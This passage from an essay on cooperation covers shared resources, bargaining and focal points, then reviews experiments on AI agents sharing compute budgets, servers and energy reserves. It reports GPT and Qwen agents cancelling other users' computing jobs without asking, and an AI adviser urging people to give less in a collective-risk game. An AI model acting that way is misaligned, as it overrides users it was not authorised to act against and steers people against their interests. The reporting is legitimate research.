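The AI could imagine a negotiation in which future people have a veto, but then it would have to decide how many of them to include and what they would be entitled to without a deal. Parfit raised another difficulty in *Reasons and Persons*. A major decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually it changes who is born. The people living with an empty aquifer might never have existed if their ancestors had saved the water, so it is hard to say the decision made them worse off. Most of us still think emptying it would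 be wrong, but we can't easily explain why by appealing to what those people would have agreed to.

Giving future people a representative is more practical. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't veto their decisions. An AI could similarly point out what an agreement would leave for later generations and suggest a limit, but the limit would take effect only if living people accepted it.

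### What people can settle anyway

Even if the villages disagree about how to share the water, both would hate to lose the canal over it. Nash's rule and equal gains both give the upper village at least 33.3 hours and the lower village at least 50, so only 16.7 hours are in dispute. An AI could recommend that the villages dig the canal, divide the other 83.3 hours, and negotiate the rest later.

The villages could also agree on a minimum gain for each. If that minimum is 20 and they agree on nothing else, the largest total comes from gains of 60 and 20. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe ways to make the total benefit as large as possible while limiting the harm to any person or group. Yudkowsky's proposal takes a similar approach by requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

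An AI can help people avoid outcomes they all reject, even if they don't agree on everything else. They still have to settle how to share the remaining gains, and delay can favour one side. Once the canal exists, the upper village may be able to take the disputed 16.7 hours of water because the water reaches it first. The villages should therefore decide before anyone starts digging who holds those hours until the dispute is settled.

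People who can't agree on a result may still agree on a procedure, such as a vote, an arbitrator or a lottery. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) describe cooperation as the process by which a society selects among the stable arrangements open to it. They argue that even an AI that could predict everyone's reactions shouldn't impose an outcome, because open procedures let people add what they know and challenge decisions. They also think that what people want changes as they interact. If so, the outcome people would agree on may depend on how the talks go, and an AI that runs the talks can't assume that outcome is fixed beforehand.

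Using a procedure to choose the distribution answers the objection that the AI would be making that choice itself. But people can usually see whom a procedure favours. A vote among all 500 villagers would suit the lower village, while one vote for each village would produce a tie. People agree more easily on a procedure that will cover many future decisions, because nobody knows which of them they will win. The fishers of Alanya accepted a lottery for their fishing spots partly because the daily rotation gave everyone a turn at the good ones.

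Conventions can also select an outcome. Schelling once asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't been able to arrange it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such obvious choices focal points. They help explain how people settle on one equilibrium when a repeated game has many. For the villages, an obvious choice is half the water each, which is also the outcome under Nash's rule.

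But "the same gain for each" is obvious too. In 1982, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan published an experiment much like the villages' problem. Pairs of players divided the chances in a lottery, with one playing for $20 and the other for $5. If they couldn't agree, neither could win anything. When the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes, agreements clustered around two splits. Some pairs took half the chances each. Others gave 80% to the player with the smaller prize, so that each could expect to win $4.

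Focal points can therefore help people settle on one agreement even when many are possible. That agreement may still be unfair, since "the upper village drinks first" could be just as obvious to villagers who have always lived that way.

An AI that both villages trust can create a focal point just by suggesting a split. That could save them months of argument, but it also gives the AI, and whoever designed it, influence over who gets the water. It would be safer for the AI to show both villages what they would get under several rules, and to suggest one only if both ask.

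## What happens when AI agents act for people who share a resource

The two villages shared one AI, which could compare their needs before suggesting a split. Many people will instead have their own agents, and those agents will use a shared calendar, budget or computer. In the token game, four agents that each served only their own user would keep all 80 tokens. In recent experiments, real AI agents have also often left their users worse off as a group, but selfishness explains less of this than it does in the token game.

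### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 invented scenarios where several simulated users wanted things they couldn't all have. Either a single agent, the coordinator, received every user's request, or each user had a separate agent. The separate agents could message each other in some cases but not in others.

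In 25 of the scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running jobs on an AI model. In one example, the jobs need nearly three times the budget. The researchers mention their deadlines and the consequences of missing them, but they don't rank their jobs against anyone else's. Their agents can start jobs and cancel any job, including other people's. There is plenty of room for compromise. One type of job has ten parts, each worth less than the one before, and the first three provide 63% of the total value, so a researcher could stop there and leave more of the budget for the others.

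The score is the value of all the finished work, as a share of the most that the budget could have produced:

| Who handles the requests | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can message each other | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't | 7% | 2% |

Many agents did nothing, so greed doesn't explain much of the low scores. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Low scores were also associated with spending on jobs that never finished.

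Poor prioritising also worsened results in three scenarios where four programmers each want a repair included in a software release, but there isn't time to test all four. The coordinator put the more valuable of any two repairs first at least 97% of the time. Separate agents did so between 19% and 49% of the time, while a random order would have done so about 50% of the time. The separate agents still achieved about 80% of the best possible result, compared with just over 90% for the coordinator.

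At a fully booked clinic, an agent could get an urgent patient an appointment that day only by moving someone with a routine one, and the agents were too reluctant to do this. More than half of the urgent patients whom Opus 5 agents failed to help in time got a booking for a later day. An agent more willing to move other patients would have served its own patient better. It would also have served the group better by the researchers' measure, which required a new appointment for the patient who had to move. Letting agents message each other didn't always help. Opus 5 agents at the clinic succeeded about 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them, though they could share information through patients' notes in both cases.

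The last setting was a group food order or booking in which one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met these requests about twice as often as separate agents did. The request nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it.

Between four and seven times a night, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without asking, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An AI that served only the group's total would therefore have a reason to interfere more, even though the researchers whose jobs were cancelled might object.

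### What helped the separate agents

If agents fail because nobody takes charge, appointing a lead might help. Paliskara and colleagues added one to the computing teams, as an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Every version did better than a team without a lead. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 beat the coordinator.

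Clear instructions could serve the same purpose as a coordinator. In the software release, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one. At the clinic, Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the researchers told every agent not to put off urgent patients, to act on what other callers said, and to book before ending the call. That is well above the 84.3% with a coordinator, but the coordinator worked without these instructions.

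Letting only a lead check out didn't help with the group orders. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5, 47% succeeded with this rule and 46% succeeded with no change. With software that blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. Each problem needed its own remedy, much as Törbel needed a rule about winter hay and Alanya needed a list of fishing spots.

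These results are good evidence that loyal agents can get in each other's way even when none of them is greedy, but weaker evidence that people should hand everything to one coordinator. The computing score adds up the value of everyone's work, so it follows the "largest total" rule from the villages' canal, and the best plan by that rule may give one researcher nothing. We therefore can't conclude from a score of 64% instead of 30% that every user gained, or that they would all have agreed to the plan.

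The coordinator also knew every request, and the simulated users had no reason to lie. Real researchers who learned that an AI favoured urgent jobs would soon exaggerate how urgent their own jobs were. A lead with no jobs of its own faces the same problem. Someone also has to appoint the lead, and as Paliskara and colleagues point out, there may be nobody who can do that when agents meet by chance.

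### Nine agents and two servers

Agents that all have accurate information about a resource can still waste it if they all react to that information in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job to run on either of two servers. The larger server had broken down and recovered, but its status report still listed it as unavailable.

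In the main test, nine agents had one chance left to run their jobs. The larger server could take six jobs and the smaller one two, so the group could finish eight. Every agent saw a record of a successful job on the larger server. Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then sent nearly every request to the larger server, which ran six jobs while the smaller one stood idle.

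Selfish, well-informed agents wouldn't do this. If eight agents choose the larger server, a ninth has a two-thirds chance of success there but is certain to succeed at the smaller one. The game is closer to Chicken than to the token game, because each agent does best by avoiding what the others choose. Telling agents from two of the models how many competitors they had didn't solve the problem.

The agents chose at the same moment from identical instructions, so they had nothing to tell them apart. If each had independently picked the larger server 74% of the time, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average. So the researchers gave each agent a random number, with no explanation of what it was for:

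| Average jobs finished, out of a possible 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No number | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| The same number for all nine agents | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| A different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

The last two rows used the same numbers and differed only in how the researchers assigned them. Alanya's fishers get a similar benefit from drawing lots. The method doesn't work on every model, though. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing the larger server whatever number it had, until the researchers added a rule matching numbers to servers.

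If a few AI models advise most drivers, a true report that one road is clear could send enough drivers there to congest it, and a more accurate report wouldn't help. The experiment was small and artificial, with two servers and one recovery, and most real systems let people try again. When the agents had a second chance, or when fewer jobs were waiting, making the same choice didn't worsen their results.

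### Draining a shared reserve

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models repeatedly decide how much to take from a shared resource that regrows, such as a fishery. All but the most powerful models of the time ran the resource down, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was key to sustaining it, as it often is for people.

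*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulation in more detail. Each group has five agents running on the same model. One version adds a reminder that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount. This is the universalisation method, which Levine and colleagues recommend as a substitute for bargaining that takes less effort, and it helped in the original experiment.

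Those models are now old, but some newer ones have a similar weakness. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model each run a home that makes electricity by day and needs it at night. Together, the homes need 11 kilowatt-hours more each night than their own surplus can supply. They can draw on a shared reserve, which refills fastest when it is half full, like the fish stock in Schaefer's model.

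When the reserve could refill by 11 kilowatt-hours or more each day, agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI all preserved it. When it could refill by at most 9.17, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The shortfall was 1.83 kilowatt-hours a night, which the homes could have roughly closed if each had used half a kilowatt-hour less than the 10 it needed. Nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half of the 24 rounds.

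The agents had instructions to keep their own power on throughout the run, so draining the reserve was bad for each of them as well as for the group. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested homes would preserve the reserve without any agreement if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the AI agents did. The difference compounds over time, so power twelve rounds ahead is worth 54% as much as power now at the first rate, and 28% at the second.

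This fits what Skyrms showed about repeated games. The agents behaved like impatient people, though we can't tell from the experiment whether they were impatient or planned badly. More reasoning made Google's model much better at preserving the reserve but made no clear difference to the other two models. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken. Valencia's farmers can do both, and might not have lasted long if they couldn't.

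### When users copy whoever earns most

Even if developers build agents that cooperate well, users may switch to ones that don't. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models wrote 9,216 strategies, first in words and then as code. In half the requests, the researchers asked for an attitude such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and in the other half for one such as "opportunistic" or "selfish".

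The strategies then played three games. One was a public goods game. In another, everyone lost a shared benefit unless at least half the group contributed. In the third, players took from a common stock that regrew if they limited what they took.

The researchers imagined 512 users, each of whom picks a model and an attitude. After four games, each user looks at one other user, chosen at random, and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

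1 / (1 + e^−(their earnings − my earnings)),

where earnings run from 0, the least a player could possibly get, to 1, the most. If the two have earned the same, the chance of copying is 50%. It is 52.5% if the other user earned 0.1 more, and 47.5% if they earned 0.1 less. So users often copy people who are doing worse than they are. But the comparison happens 2,000 times, and over so many rounds even a small bias can transform the population. A few users also switch at random.

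The table shows where the population ended up. Welfare is the group's total earnings, on a scale from the lowest possible to the highest.

| Game | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Half must contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

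Small groups do better partly by luck. If half the users are cooperative, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators. Such a group can earn enough that others copy its members. A group of 64 will almost never consist only of cooperators, and in a mixed group a selfish user usually earns more than the cooperators.

However, part of the difference comes from the design of the games. In the public goods game, every contribution doubles and the whole group shares the proceeds. A contributor in a group of 4 gets back half of what they gave, and one in a group of 64 gets back 3%, so members of the larger group have a stronger temptation to free ride. A good like the weather forecast, which is worth as much to each person however many people use it, would be a fairer test of size alone.

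The imitation rule also assumes that users can see what others earn, care about nothing else, and can switch freely. The agents can't talk, recognise each other or punish anyone, which removes nearly everything that Ostrom's villagers relied on. They were selfish because the researchers asked for selfishness. Willis and colleagues present their results as a sign of the risks rather than a precise prediction, which seems right.

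A related experiment had a more hopeful result. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a shared pool. If they fall short, they may all lose whatever they have kept. An equal share is 20 each, and four of the five models gave roughly that at every risk of loss above zero.

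Within one group, whoever gives least always ends up with the most, so a model that gives little will spread if users compare themselves only with the other five players. But among 30 agents playing in changing groups of six, a model that gave exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk. At those risk levels, agents in successful groups earned more than agents in failed groups, and users who compared results across groups would copy the successful agents. This is consistent with Willis and colleagues, because the number of users grew while each group stayed small. It suggests that imitation is less dangerous if people can see how other groups are doing, as the students who migrated to the group with sanctions could.

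The models did not cooperate very intelligently in this experiment. Four of the five also contributed their users' money when there was no risk of a disaster. Several correctly answered which choice would pay more but kept contributing anyway. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced this waste in most of them. Their cooperation was also fragile, because a group in which everyone gives exactly 20 has no margin for error. If one agent skips the last round, the pool ends at 118 and the whole group is exposed to the catastrophe.

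### People with an AI adviser

In other experiments, people make the decisions and an AI only advises them. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, recruited 1,283 people to play a similar game in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, a player had 10 tokens, and a group of five had to put in 30. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost the tokens they had kept. After making a first choice, some players chatted with an AI and could then change that choice. In some versions, the AI tailored its arguments to how generous the player had seemed in an earlier test.

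| What players received | Rounds in which the group succeeded, out of 5 | Average tokens given | Average bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| A fixed message urging them to give | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| An AI urging them to give more | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| The same, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| An AI urging them to give less | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| The same, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

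The cooperative AI had most of its effect in the first round, and this soon faded. The selfish AI was still lowering contributions in the last round. That is worrying, but the two AIs weren't tested on equal terms. Players without any help already gave slightly more than the 6 tokens each that the group needed, so a cooperative AI had little left to improve. The selfish AI also suggested larger changes, usually giving 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative one suggested giving 1 more.

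The selfish advice was bad even for selfish players. Suppose the other four players give 6 tokens each. A player who also gives 6 keeps 4, while one who gives nothing keeps all 10 only if the disaster doesn't happen, and so keeps 2 on average. Every player in a group had the same kind of assistant, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only one player has a selfish assistant. That player might well gain if the others gave enough to make up the shortfall.

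An AI that only explains the situation may achieve less. Møller and colleagues cite several studies in which AI assistants did little or nothing for cooperation. One is *Norms in Conflict: Why AI Advisors Fail to Improve Human Coordination* (2026), by Zhongheng Qiao, Alex Tabarrok, Robertas Zubrickas and Timothy Cason. Tabarrok designed the contract for the flood barrier, so he had no obvious reason to hope for this result. The finding counts against the idea that an AI could get the token players to cooperate just by showing them the table of incomes. The table shows what each choice pays, but a conditional cooperator mostly wants to know what the others will do. In the voting experiments, people did change their minds when they saw how other groups had behaved.

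People may also take advice less seriously when it comes from a machine. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) reports that players cooperated more in stag hunts, and gave more in public goods games, after advice from a person than after advice from an AI. They were also willing to pay more for human advice. Far more people use AI now, so that preference may have weakened. It may also matter less when the AI is a member of the group. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, conclude that the members' behavior drives cooperation in mixed groups, whether those members are people or machines.

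### Handing over the decision

Handing every decision to an artificial agent has looked more promising than taking advice. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues in which some participants chose a program at the start to play every round of the collective-risk game for them. Their groups reached the target more often than groups of people who played for themselves, although participants expected the programs to be less generous than people. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with programs.

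A likely reason is that someone who delegates has to decide once, before anything has gone wrong. They can't give less in the sixth round because they are discouraged or want to punish a partner who gave too little in the fifth. Automatic payments might help the borrowers in Sierra Leone for the same reason.

The programs in that experiment followed simple fixed rules, though, so participants knew roughly what they were choosing. A person who delegates to a language model usually states an aim in ordinary words, which the model has to interpret. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues ran, groups made up entirely of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies earned almost the lowest total possible. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was given the same requests for selfish strategies, but its groups did well because its strategies mostly cooperated until the last round. Two users who ask for the same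 thing can therefore make very different choices, depending on which company's model they use.
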